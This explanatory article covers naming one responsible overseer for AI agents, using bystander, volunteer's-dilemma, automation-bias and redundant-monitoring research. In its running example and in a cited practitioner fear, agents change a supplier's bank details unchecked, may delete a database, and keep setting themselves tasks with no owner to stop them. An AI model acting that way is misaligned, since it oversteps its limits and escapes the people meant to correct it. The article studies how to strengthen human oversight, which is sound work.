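# Naming the Person Responsible for Supervising an Automated System or a Monitoring Task

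## What it means to name an overseer

Naming an overseer means recording that one identified person is responsible for watching a particular system, item, area or period. This record, called a *named assignment*, can be a line in a register, a rota on a wall or a field in a ticketing program. The *overseer* is the person who watches a system or group and whom others expect to step in when something goes wrong.

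Companies have begun to name overseers for *AI agents*, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools, accounts or other software. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that queries a database, fetches market data, runs a calculation and emails the result. A language model picks the steps as it goes, so nobody has a complete list beforehand. A task can take from a handful of steps to thousands.

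Suppose a company runs thirty agents to handle supplier invoices. Three engineers, Ines, Paul and Hana, share an inbox, and monitoring software sends an alert there whenever an agent does something unusual. One afternoon they get an alert that agent 17 has changed a supplier's bank details. Ines is busy and assumes that Paul, who set the agent up, will look into it. Paul assumes that Hana will, because she usually gets to the inbox first. Hana sees that both colleagues have opened the alert and assumes it has been dealt with. Nobody checks the change, and at five o'clock the supplier's payment goes to the new account.

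Each engineer could instead be given ten agents in a written list, with agent 17 assigned to Hana. If the same alert then arrived, Ines and Paul might still see it, but all three would know that Hana was responsible for dealing with it. If it went unanswered, their manager would know whom to ask. Naming Hana doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because she may be away or lack permission to freeze a payment.

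What went wrong with the shared inbox is what psychologists call *diffusion of responsibility*, the weakening of each person's sense of duty to act when others could act too. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, gave three reasons why it might happen among onlookers. Everyone present shares the duty to help, so nobody in particular is under pressure to act. They also share any later blame. And people who know that others are present, but cannot see what they are doing, can each assume that somebody has already started to help. Hana was in that position, because she could tell that her colleagues had looked at the alert but not whether they had done anything about it.

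*Social loafing* is putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. If the three engineers had to go through the agents' logs together every Friday, they might all turn up but only skim them.

The usual argument for keeping several people on the inbox is *redundancy*, which means having a second person or device do the same check so that one can catch what the other misses. The argument is good when the second check actually happens, but an alert that any of three people may answer does not get three checks, and sometimes it gets none. A company can have redundancy and still name the person responsible for each check. For example, Hana can be named to answer the alert and Ines to review Hana's decision the next morning.

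### Watching, intervening and answering

Saying that Hana is "responsible for agent 17" could mean that she watches it, has the power to intervene, or answers for the result. People often treat these as the same thing.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe monitoring as continuously observing a system and comparing what it does with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. They say monitoring can fail because the relevant signs never reach the overseer, or because the overseer misses or misreads them.

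A common way to miss the signs is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or its silence, without enough checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the standard definition, which covers errors of commission (following bad advice) and errors of omission (missing a problem because the system failed to detect it). *Deciding with the machine*, an article on nursing, describes an error of omission in which a novice delays reporting a patient's subtle decline because the system did not flag anything. Hana would make the same mistake if she took a lack of messages as proof that her agents were behaving properly.

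The power to intervene is the power to change what happens, for instance by correcting an output, halting a process or passing the case to someone senior. Designers often provide it through a *human-in-the-loop* arrangement, in which a person must approve, or can stop, what an automated system does. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) use "human-in-the-loop" only when nothing takes effect without the person's approval. When the person can stop a process that otherwise runs by itself, they call it "human-on-the-loop". If agent 17 has to wait for Hana's approval before it changes bank details, her inattention delays a payment, but if the agent goes ahead unless she objects, her inattention lets the payment through. One person can be in both positions at once, as in Baum and Laux's example of a car that needs human confirmation to change lanes but chooses its own route unless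 a human overrides it.

The overseer's power also has to be real. An overseer has only the appearance of a choice when the stop button does not work or the workplace disregards the overseer's actions by default, two problems that Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point to in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*.

Someone who answers for the result is *accountable*, which means they must explain their conduct to someone who can judge it and attach consequences. This follows a definition from public administration in Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, which describes a relationship between an actor and a "forum". The forum may be a superior, a court, a parliament or a professional body, and it can question the actor and pass judgement. Consequences need not follow, but they must be possible, since otherwise the actor is only supplying information. Bovens distinguishes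 accountability, which comes after the fact, from control in general, which includes orders and budgets that steer conduct beforehand. Still, people who expect questions often adjust in advance. If Hana knows her manager will ask on Wednesday about a payment made on Tuesday, she may check it more carefully, even though the question would come too late to stop it.

Organisations often have good reasons for giving these duties and powers to different people. A trainee on the night desk may watch every agent but have no permission to pause one, because the company does not want a newcomer halting payments by mistake. A systems administrator can cut off any agent in seconds but has no reason to monitor what the agents do. The finance director answers to the board for a misdirected payment without ever having seen an alert. A clerk whose approval the software requires has the power to block an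 action, but can click "approve" two hundred times a day without reading anything, so that nobody is checking what the agents do.

The split does little harm as long as these people can reach each other in time, as when the trainee phones the administrator, who pauses the agent. It does more harm when someone has to answer for something they could neither see nor stop. Gaube and colleagues warn that giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm creates an illusion of human control. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), which proposes a designated human owner for every AI agent, likewise says the owner's accountability should be more than a formality.

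Sterz and colleagues say that an effective overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions, which roughly means wanting to reduce the risk. Self-control includes the ability to stay attentive, which may be impossible for any normal person if the job is dull enough. Writing Hana's name on a list may give her some of the right intentions, but it gives her none of the other three.

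### The parts of an assignment

A complete assignment can fit in one sentence, such as "Hana oversees agents 11 to 20 from nine to five on weekdays, may pause any of them and freeze their payments without asking anyone first, and hands over to Paul at five and whenever she is away." This specifies the overseer, the agents she oversees, her hours, her powers, and her replacement, and leaving out any one of these causes a different problem.

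Naming "the platform team" instead of "Hana" brings back the problem of the shared inbox. Naming two people can have much the same effect if nobody has divided the work between them. In the case of a hiring system, Gaube and colleagues saw a risk of diffusion of responsibility between two people who both formally held the role of overseer. Daria Hvizdalova, who leads AI adoption at the company Make, says in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* that "if nobody's name is on it, it shouldn't be running."

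If Hana's assignment says only that she "oversees invoice agents", without listing their numbers, an agent that someone in purchasing set up last week may have no owner. A register is the obvious remedy. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes one in which every agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose written by that owner, only the permissions the purpose requires, and an expiry date. The purpose line matters because an agent stores its instruction but not the reason for it. Without that line, an overseer who inherits agent 17 cannot tell whether it is supposed to change bank details. *Who Governs the Machine?* adds a permanent identifier for each agent, which appears in every log entry, so that an investigator can trace an action to the agent and its owner.

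If the assignment doesn't specify a period, Hana is on duty indefinitely, which in practice means whenever she is awake and at work. When an alert arrives at three in the morning, Hana is asleep. Ines, who is up late and sees it, leaves it alone because it is Hana's. In this respect the named assignment works less well than the shared inbox, where Ines might have picked the alert up. A period also needs an end, because agents keep running after the people who started them have moved on to other things. For this reason, *Who Can Say No?* proposes that each agent stop on its expiry date unless someone renews it.

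An overseer needs the power to intervene. Without it, Hana sees the changed bank details at ten past two and spends the rest of the afternoon looking for somebody who can stop the payment. According to ITPro's article, the owner of an AI workflow must have the authority to change or suspend it. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports a related fear among practitioners, that agents will keep setting themselves tasks with no clear owner to switch them off. The fear is worse where an agent can write to the company's systems, since some of the damage it can do there is permanent. It also helps to decide in advance when the overseer should intervene. Gaube and colleagues' template for documenting oversight covers decision thresholds and escalation procedures as well as the authority to halt a system. An overseer who can stop an agent but has no threshold for doing so may well hesitate,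 because stopping an agent that is working properly has a downside too.

The last part concerns the *handover*, the transfer of responsibility from one named person to the next. An assignment that doesn't provide for one can work until Hana resigns, but then her agents keep running and their alerts go to a closed account. IT Brew's *Who really controls AI in an organization?* (2025) considers companies that leave their AI tools to one tech-savvy employee, who then quits. In it, Zander Deitz of the software company Productiv warns that without a system a newcomer can understand on day one, the successor's work falls months behind. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises a more extreme case, in which an agent keeps operating after its owner dies. A handover therefore has to pass on what Hana knows as well as her title. It also needs an exact time that both people understand in the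 same way. If Hana believes that Paul took over at five, and Paul believes that Hana is finishing whatever came in before five, neither of them will handle an alert that arrived at 4:58.

*Who Can Say No?* compares giving control to an agent with granting a power of attorney, which must be in writing, name a person, set limits, and be revocable. The paper finds none of these four features in how people hand control to agents today. They are also a fair test of an overseer's assignment, but the comparison leaves out the need for a successor. An agent keeps running after its overseer leaves, whereas nobody goes on acting under a power of attorney after its holder dies.

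### What to assign, and to whom

Hana is assigned to systems, and she keeps the same ten agents from week to week, an arrangement called a *standing assignment*. It lets her learn what is normal for each agent, so she may recognise an odd change that would mean nothing to Paul. Its weakness is that work can be spread unevenly. If eight alerts come from her agents in one morning, Hana is swamped while her colleagues are idle.

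In a *per-item assignment*, each alert or request goes to one named person when it arrives. This spreads the work better. But three strange changes by agent 17 may go to three different engineers, none of whom sees the pattern, and an agent that never triggers an alert has no overseer.

A company can also divide the work by area, as lifeguards divide a pool. One engineer might oversee every agent that can touch payments. A new payments agent then has an overseer as soon as it starts running, without anyone editing a list, but problems are likely where areas meet, such as when a payments agent passes a job to one in customer service. If the company divides the work by period instead, one person is responsible for everything that happens during a shift. Every alert then has an overseer, but when a fault builds up over three weeks, the person on each shift sees only a small part of it. Other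 fields divide the work in their own ways. Childcare rules, for example, assign each child to an adult.

Most organisations will want more than one unit, because different problems show up at different scales. In the hospital example that Gaube and colleagues use, a radiologist, whose unit is an item, corrects an AI-generated report for one patient, while a clinical safety officer, whose unit is the system, watches for a decline in accuracy over many patients. Each job needs its own named person, because careful work by the radiologist will not make up for the lack of a safety officer.

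The named overseer may be a human being, whom lawyers call a natural person, or an organisation, which can also hold legal duties. The EU AI Act requires natural persons to oversee high-risk AI systems. There are also good reasons to name an organisation. Bovens describes the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to what a large organisation does that an outsider struggles to work out who did what. A court can skip that inquiry by holding the whole organisation to account, and an organisation can usually pay damages that an engineer could not. Jerry Caviston, chief executive of Archive360, argues in ITPro's article that a business that gives an agent access to its systems must be accountable for the agent's use and cannot simply blame the vendor.

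However, a person in the company has to read the alert, and a record that names only the company doesn't show which person. How much that person should answer for is a separate matter. Bovens considers schemes in which the top official takes the blame for everyone, or in which any member may take the blame for the whole, and finds both hard to square with ordinary ideas of fairness. Bovens finds it morally far more adequate to hold each individual to account in proportion to their own contribution. On that view, Hana answers for how she handled the alert, and whoever allowed agent 17 to change bank details without approval answers for that. Donna Wilczek, of the software company Basware, divides responsibility the same way in ITPro's article. She says the executive who approves an agent's role is responsible for the design, and the employee who reviews one exception is responsible only for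 the decision they are actually able to make.

Many records name a role instead of a person. A title such as "the duty engineer" stays valid when someone resigns, but it identifies nobody until a rota assigns a particular engineer to each hour. The overseer also does not have to be the person who operates the system. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) allows for users and overseers to be different people, and for a team to share the oversight. Christian Petersen, chief technology officer of Neuralogics Group, tells IT Brew that every AI system needs both a business owner and a technical owner. That can work if the business owner decides whether the agent is still doing something the company wants, and the technical owner decides which data it may reach. An alert about changed bank details could belong to either of them, so unless they have agreed beforehand who takes it, neither is clearly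 responsible.

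## Why several watchers can do worse than one

Each person added to a shared inbox is one more person who might answer a message, but their presence makes everyone else a little less likely to answer. A company gains from adding people only if the first effect is larger. Psychologists first measured the drop in each person's likelihood of responding by staging emergencies.

### Bystanders on an intercom and in the street

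Darley and Latané designed their experiment after newspapers reported that 38 people had watched a murder in New York in 1964 without helping, an account that later researchers have questioned. They put each student participant alone in a small room to discuss the personal problems of college life over an intercom with other people, whose voices were actually recordings. One recorded speaker mentioned early on that he was prone to seizures. When his turn came again, he began to stammer, asked for help, choked and went quiet. Only one microphone worked at a time, so participants could hear the seizure but could not find out how anyone else was responding. The experimenters varied how many other people participants believed were listening, and timed how long they took to leave the room and report the seizure.

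Of the participants who thought nobody else had heard the fit, 85% reported it before the voice cut out, about two minutes in. The share fell to 62% among those who believed one other person was listening and to 31% among those who believed four others were. Average response times rose from 52 seconds to 93 and then 166. Psychologists call this the *bystander effect*, the finding that a person is less likely to help when others are present.

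Many of the participants who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and sweating palms when the experimenter came in, and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these participants were still deciding whether to help. Participants in the larger groups said they had been aware of the other listeners but that this had made no difference. If a manager asks three engineers whether sharing an inbox makes them less careful, they may also sincerely but mistakenly say no.

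But the victim needs only one person to act. If n listeners each act independently with probability P, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − P)^n. With the three helping rates, this formula gives the victim an 85% chance of help from one listener, 86% from two and 84% from five. The fall in each person's willingness almost exactly offset the gain in numbers, but so close a match is partly luck, because two of the three conditions had only 13 participants. Help did come later in larger groups. By 45 seconds, about half of the single listeners had helped, but nobody in the largest group had. A delay like that can be harmless for a payment that leaves at five o'clock, but it may be too long when an agent is deleting a database.

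Later experiments mostly found the same effect. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled 105 estimates from studies with more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. The effect was weaker in dangerous situations. Fischer and colleagues attribute this to people recognising dangerous emergencies faster and more clearly, which makes them more agitated and so more likely to help. In an earlier experiment by Fischer, reported in The Psychologist, participants saw a man become aggressive towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of the people sitting alone went to help her, against 6% of those sitting with another supposed participant who refused to get involved. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%. Most monitoring alerts are more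 like the situation with the skinny man, because a line of text about a changed account number may mean fraud or nothing.

Victims seem to fare much better outside the laboratory. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied 219 recordings of street conflicts from public cameras in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, for example by calming an aggressor or pulling someone away, and the odds of an intervention rose by 10% with each additional bystander. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, a review of this and later camera studies, concludes that getting bystanders to intervene is not the main problem in serious emergencies.

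These results are compatible with the bystander effect. Suppose a lone passer-by would step in half the time, and each person in a crowd of ten only a fifth of the time. The victim would still be more likely to get help from the crowd, because the chance that at least one of the ten steps in is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. Philpot and colleagues measured only whether the victim got help, not whether each bystander was less likely to act than they would have been alone.

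It is harder to say how far findings from the street apply to an inbox. The clips had about 16 bystanders on average, all of whom could see the fight and whether anybody had stepped in. Three engineers looking at an opened alert are a smaller group with less information. But isolation does not always make groups fail. Philpot and colleagues cite Stalder's reanalysis of older experiments, in which victims were more likely to get help from larger groups even when the bystanders were in separate places and knew only that the others existed.

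### The volunteer's dilemma

A group can fail to act even when everyone understands the situation and calculates correctly, so fear and confusion can't be the whole explanation. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) shows this with a game in which one person's effort is enough for everyone, but each player would prefer that someone else made it.

Suppose n engineers see the same alert. Whoever checks it spends an amount of time c. If nobody does, each engineer loses a larger amount b. For example, if a check takes ten minutes and every engineer has to spend fifty minutes clearing up after a missed alert, then c/b = 0.2.

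An engineer who acts loses c for certain. An engineer who waits loses b, but only if all n − 1 colleagues wait too. If q is the probability that any one of them waits, the expected loss from waiting is b × q^(n−1). When this is less than c, everyone does better by waiting, and then nobody acts. When it is more than c, everyone does better by acting, and then each could have left it to the others. If all the engineers behave alike, the only stable point is where the two losses are equal:

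b × q^(n−1) = c, which gives q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).

Each engineer therefore acts with probability 1 − (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The probability that all n engineers wait is q^n, which equals (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). An engineer who is alone always acts, because nobody else will and ten minutes is less than fifty.

| Engineers who see the alert | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
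| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

An engineer is indifferent between acting and waiting only when the chance that all the colleagues wait is 20%, however many colleagues there are. The chance that this engineer also waits grows with the group, so the failure rate in the last column climbs towards 20% without reaching it. The extra people don't save anyone effort either. Each engineer expects to lose ten minutes per alert, counting both checks and missed alerts, so a group of five loses an average of fifty minutes on an alert that one of them could have handled in ten.

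The calculation assumes that all the engineers notice the alert, face the same losses and know what they are. It also assumes that they care only about their own losses, that any one of them can solve the problem, and that they decide at the same moment without talking. Most of these assumptions do not hold for real teams, and sometimes that helps the team.

Talking matters most, because it lets the players reach the game's other equilibria, in which one person always acts and the rest are right to leave it to that person. Archetti (2009), in *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group*, points out that these equilibria work only if the players settle in advance who will act, which a named assignment does. Once everyone knows that the alert is Hana's, she has nobody to wait for, and the chance that nobody acts falls to zero as long as she sees it. The team loses ten minutes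 in total, and its members can share this work by taking turns, as Florida scrub jays do when they watch for predators. Archetti describes family groups of these birds in which one sentinel relieves another with little overlap.

Differences between people can also settle who should act. If Paul can check agent 17 in two minutes because he set it up, he is the obvious person to do it. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2018), in *Heterogeneous Groups Overcome the Diffusion of Responsibility Problem in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, argue that unequal groups can overcome the problem for this kind of reason.

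Experiments support only half of the model's prediction. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, had people play the game in groups of different sizes. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the model predicts, but contrary to the model, larger groups were also less likely to have no volunteer at all. Goeree and colleagues can account for this by adding some randomness to people's choices. If everyone has even a small chance of volunteering for reasons outside the model, a big enough group will usually contain somebody who does.

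Some people would also rather be the one who acts. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, gave ten dollars to all but one member of each group and asked whether anyone would give up a little to help the member who got nothing. Between 15% and 36% volunteered as soon as they could, even though somebody else might have paid if they had waited. The share was highest when helping cost one dollar and the experimenters announced who had paid, and lowest when it cost four dollars and nobody would know who had paid.

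A shared inbox may appear to a manager to work only because one such person on the team answers every alert. Paul relied on Hana to be that person, and the alert about agent 17 went unanswered. Checking routine alerts is also duller than helping a stranger in trouble, and these experiments don't show how many people stay eager after two hundred alerts.

### Two people checking the same machine

Redundancy depends on a second check, which would be wasted effort in the volunteer's dilemma. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gives the usual arithmetic. If one inspector finds 70% of faulty parts, two who work independently should find 91%, because both miss the same part only 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of the time. A third would raise the figure to 97.3%. The calculation fails if the inspectors tend to miss the same parts, or if each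 looks less carefully because the other is there.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, tested whether people look less carefully when they think someone else is checking too. Their 36 participants, nearly all students, worked in a simulated control room of a chemical plant. Software described the state of one reaction chamber after another, and participants could verify each description by opening two raw readings. They also had to keep up with two other tasks. Some worked alone. Others believed that the person at the next desk was verifying the same descriptions and that only the team's result counted.

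People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 descriptions, while people with a partner averaged 85 each. Pairs covered 125 between them, counting every description that at least one partner had checked. Two people checking independently at the solo rate would have covered about 137. Over the 48 minutes, people working alone came to check slightly more and people with partners slightly less, so the gap between the two groups widened. Yet both groups reported similar motivation afterwards.

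Pairs made 13 more checks than a single person. The difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest real gain. The software never made a mistake during the session, so the experiment measured effort rather than missed faults.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments, in which participants had real failures to find. People who worked in pairs and expected only a team evaluation made fewer checks than people working alone and found 25% fewer failures. Even with both partners' results combined, these pairs did no better than one person. When partners expected individual feedback after the experiment, each monitored about as well as a person working alone, and together they did better than one person.

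The feedback came only at the end, so expecting it must have kept people checking. Hana's manager relies on the same expectation by asking on Wednesday about Tuesday's payments. The remedy also left both people on the task, so a company that records who checked what may be able to keep two watchers without either making less effort.

A different problem arises when both people trust the same faulty instrument. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, compared 48 pairs of students with 48 students working alone on a simulated flying task. An automated aid announced events that needed a response, but it failed to announce six of them and gave six wrong instructions. The gauges and map on the same screen were always right, and the experimenters had told everyone so. Pairs did no better than individuals. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the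 six wrong instructions. In another of the report's experiments, people with an aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while people without one missed 0.18.

Cymek and colleagues point out that Skitka did not measure how much each crew member monitored, so social loafing may or may not explain the crews' failure. The co-pilots also had to do 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Either way, naming one of the two as overseer would have left them just as dependent on the aid. Telling participants that they *must* verify the aid's directions had no effect, and neither did showing the word "Verify" on the screen. Training participants about the errors people typically make with such aids reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but it did not help with the unannounced events.

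People can leave work to an automated aid as they would to a colleague. In Skitka's experiment comparing people with and without an aid, those who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) later looked for social loafing in people working alongside a robot, in *Lean back or lean in?*

### Two clinicians and one alert

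Mistakes in hour-long laboratory sessions hurt nobody. In *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting*, Singh, Thomas and colleagues followed alerts about real patients at a veterans' hospital in Houston and its clinics between November 2007 and June 2008. When a radiologist marked a scan as critically abnormal, the records system sent an alert to the clinician who had ordered it. Of 123,638 scans, 1,196 produced such an alert. Reviewers searched the patients' records for any response, such as a further test or a call to the patient, and telephoned the clinicians when they found none.

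After four weeks, 92 of the alerts, or 7.7%, still had no timely follow-up. Opening the alert made little difference. Clinicians failed to follow up 7.3% of the alerts that someone had opened and 9.7% of those that nobody had, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Of the 92 scans, 26 eventually led to a new diagnosis, and 11 of those diagnoses were cancer.

For some scans, the system also alerted a second clinician, usually as a safeguard. These alerts had about twice the odds of a missed follow-up (an odds ratio of 1.99). Doubling the odds would raise a 5% risk to about 9.5%. The researchers counted an alert as followed up if either clinician had acted, so the double alerts did worse despite having two chances to succeed. According to AuntMinnie's *Some critical alerts for imaging tests are ignored, study shows*, 53 of the 92 neglected alerts had gone to at least two clinicians. Singh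 and colleagues suggest that each clinician may have assumed the other was dealing with it. Seven of the clinicians they telephoned said, without being asked, that the follow-up was somebody else's job.

This looks like the shared inbox, but the hospital did not assign second alerts at random. The system sent one to the patient's regular clinician when a trainee, a specialist or a substitute had ordered the scan. Such people may see the patient only once, and the regular clinician may not know why they wanted the scan, so follow-up might have been worse even with a single recipient. Trainees also left far more alerts unopened than senior doctors did. The statistical model adjusted for some differences between cases, but it could not separate the effect of a second recipient from the effect of the situation that caused the system to add one. The confidence interval, from 1.06 to 3.48, is also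 consistent with anything from a tiny effect to a large one.

In the same study, when the radiologist also spoke to a clinician, by telephone or in person, the odds of a missed follow-up were only 0.12 times as high. With a call, unlike an alert, a particular person answers and both sides know the message has arrived. But the same caution applies here, because Singh and colleagues think radiologists probably called only about urgent, life-threatening findings, which clinicians would have acted on sooner anyway. Half of the 92 neglected cases received proper care within a week of the researchers' own calls. That fits the idea that speaking to one person prompts action, although the study had no comparison group of cases in which nobody called.

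A hospital could test whether unclear responsibility is the cause by keeping the second alert and stating in it which of the two clinicians must act. If it is, the gap between single and double alerts should shrink. If the cause is instead that trainees and substitutes lose contact with their patients, naming them would help little, and naming the regular clinician would work better.

### When a second watcher helps

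Second checks work better when one person follows the other and each has a separate job, as when Ines reviews Hana's decisions the next morning. Whoever sets up the review still has to decide whether Ines should see Hana's verdict before reaching her own.

Cymek and Manzey tested both arrangements in 2022 with a simulated quality-control task, in experiments summarised in Cymek's later paper. When the second checker could not see the first one's verdicts, neither reduced their effort. When the second checker saw the verdicts and the first was highly reliable, the second checked far less and found fewer defects. The second checker did not put the saved effort into their other task. Under both arrangements, the two people together still found more defects than one person working alone.

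Cymek then repeated the comparison with a task modelled on breast-cancer screening, in which people searched images for rare targets. In each experiment, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, with one partner inspecting the images after the other. When partners could not see each other's marks, neither made less effort, and the pairs found more targets than people working alone but also raised more false alarms. When the second inspectors could see the first inspectors' marks, they spent less time on each image. They found about as many targets as the first inspectors and raised fewer false alarms, and the pairs still did better than people working alone.

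Hiding the first verdict therefore helps maintain the second reviewer's effort but can reduce accuracy somewhat. For a payment of a million euros, the company might accept the false alarms and have Ines decide before seeing Hana's verdict. For small routine changes, it could show her Hana's verdict and let her spend less time.

The second person's effort also depends on how good they believe the first to be. Cymek describes a study of document checking in which people spent less time and missed more errors when a highly reliable colleague had checked first, but not when the colleague was less reliable. In an experiment on inspecting copper components, second inspectors did not slacken even when told that their partner was very experienced, but they could see that the partner had found only 66% of the flaws. Ines's review is most likely to become a formality if Hana is known to be excellent.

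A second watcher should also use a different source of information from the first. In Skitka's experiment, the gauges could have exposed the aid's mistakes, but people who relied on the aid made the same mistakes together. If Hana works from the monitoring software's alerts, Ines could telephone the supplier or compare the new account number with the signed contract. Ines might then catch a change that the software didn't flag.

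Adding people helps only up to a point. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Scott Sagan, who studies the safety of nuclear facilities, in which each added person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. At that rate, crews of two or three still do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse. The drop in reliability will vary from job to job, so a company would have to measure its own.

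Airport screening machines insert fake images of weapons among the real scans, so that screeners see threats often enough to keep finding them. A company could adapt this method by planting a few fake changes of bank details and counting how many Hana catches, and how many of the rest Ines catches.

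## What changes when one person is named

Experiments on bystanders usually vary how many people could act. A few instead vary whether one particular person has the job, which tests a named assignment more directly.

### Watching a stranger's radio

In the summer of 1972, researchers staged thefts at Jones Beach, New York. One researcher left a portable radio on a beach blanket and walked away, and another took it. Sometimes the radio's owner had first asked someone nearby to watch it. According to ABC News' *Re-Creating the 'Beach Blanket Experiment'* (2009), 20% of people intervened when the owner had asked nobody, compared with 95% when the owner had asked. The Science of Success Podcast, retelling the experiment from the book *Influence*, gives the counts as 4 out of 20 thefts and 19 out of 20. With so few thefts, the true rates could be some way from these figures, but chance would almost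 never produce so wide a gap.

The experiment comes from Moriarty's *Crime, Commitment, and the Responsive Bystander* (1975), which separates noticing the theft from acting on it. People who had agreed to watch the radio were more likely to notice the theft and, if they noticed, more likely to stop it. An intervention rate of 20% could arise, for example, if half of the neighbours noticed and two in five of those acted. Darley and Latané's intercom experiment could measure only whether people acted, because everyone heard the seizure. In monitoring, noticing matters at least as much as acting, because a named overseer who looks more often will catch things that a willing but unassigned colleague never sees.

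Moriarty repeated the experiment in New York's Automat cafeterias, where a thief took a suitcase while its owner was away. Customers who had agreed to watch it were again more likely to stop the thief. Moriarty suggests that bystanders often feel torn about stepping in, and that a promise made beforehand simplifies the decision.

The request may also have helped people interpret what they saw. Someone who has just spoken to the radio's owner knows that the person carrying it off is somebody else. Anyone else might take the thief for a friend fetching it. When ABC News restaged the beach thefts for television, a man who had thought of calling the lifeguard said he hadn't because "maybe it's nothing."

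People may also help a victim because they have already met. In the television version, nobody got involved when the actress had no contact with her neighbours. After she exchanged a few words with one couple, the husband followed the thief for more than 200 yards, which his wife said was unlike him. This was entertainment and proves little, but Moriarty's request also created both an acquaintance and a duty, while a name in a register creates only a duty.

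Austin (1979), in *Sex Differences in Bystander Intervention in a Theft*, staged thefts in front of college students sitting alone in a corridor. An experimenter asked each student to watch some belongings, then left them nearby and walked away. A second experimenter came up, examined the belongings and conspicuously took them. A pretest had shown that a prior verbal commitment was "absolutely necessary for intervention", so every student in the main experiments made one.

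Unlike the beach experiment, the pretest rules out diffusion of responsibility, because the students who let the thief go were alone and had nobody to leave the problem to. They seem to have felt that the belongings were none of their business. An engineer who is the only person to see an odd alert may feel the same about an agent that belongs to no one in particular.

People who had promised to watch the belongings did not always intervene in a theft. The belongings ranged from cheap folders to an electronic calculator, which was valuable at the time. Women intervened at high rates in both cases, but men did so at high rates only when the loss was large. Female victims got more help than male ones, but the thief's sex made no difference. People who have accepted a job may still decide that a particular incident is too small to bother with.

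### Naming a code reviewer at Meta

When an engineer at Meta changes the company's software, at least one other engineer must accept the change before it goes into use. The engineer who wrote it can choose particular people or a whole team to review it. Some engineers choose a team because any member would do, and others because they don't know who would be best. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, suspected that reviews assigned to a team were slow because each member was leaving them to the rest.

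A randomised experiment in spring 2023 split 12,500 authors evenly into two groups. When an author assigned only a team to a review, the software left the assignment unchanged in the first group, but in the second it also named one person, picked at random from the three its recommendation system ranked highest. The team remained on the review, so a colleague could still step in.

Naming an individual cut the time in review by 11.6%, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. Time in review includes the time a change spends waiting for a reviewer or being reviewed, but not the time its author spends reworking it. A 20-hour review would be about two hours and twenty minutes shorter.

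Reviewers could have saved that time by approving changes without reading them. To check, Rigby and colleagues measured how long reviewers spent looking at each change, and found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.37). One developer worried that the new assignments would take people away from their other reviews, so the researchers also checked changes that already had an individual reviewer, and found no significant slowdown. Meta then began naming an individual on every review assigned only to a team.

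The software also chose a suitable person to name. Its ranking depended most on how long candidates had spent looking at the author's earlier changes and how many reviews they had been receiving. Reviews may therefore have sped up because they reached the right person. Two other experiments in the same paper count somewhat against this explanation. In one, covering 82,000 changes, a better recommendation system increased how often at least one of its top three suggested reviewers took part, from 59% of changes to 73%, but time in review did not change significantly. In the other, covering 28,000 authors, the system favored less busy reviewers, again with no significant effect on time. In both experiments, though, authors picked from a list of suggestions, so the comparison is indirect. Naming a random member of the team would be a cleaner test.

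The experiment did not measure how many defects reviewers caught, although catching defects is the main reason for having reviews. Two people can look at the same change for ten minutes and only one find the bug. Rigby and colleagues also did not report how often the named person did the review, or whether other team members stopped looking once they saw a colleague's name. Their result is good evidence that naming someone gets a faster response, but it is still unknown whether the response is also better.

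### Expecting to answer for the result

Some overseers already know that a job is theirs and still do it badly. In Skitka's simulated flying task, people working alone with an automated aid followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six. They estimated that the aid was correct about 82% of the time, below its actual 94%, but their doubts evidently didn't make them check its directions.

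Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied whether people would check more if they expected to justify what they had done. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), an early report of this work, describes a series of studies in a simulated cockpit. People who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance were significantly less likely to show automation bias. Wilkins's thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (2019), reviews the fuller paper from 2000 and reports that accountability reduced errors of both omission and commission.

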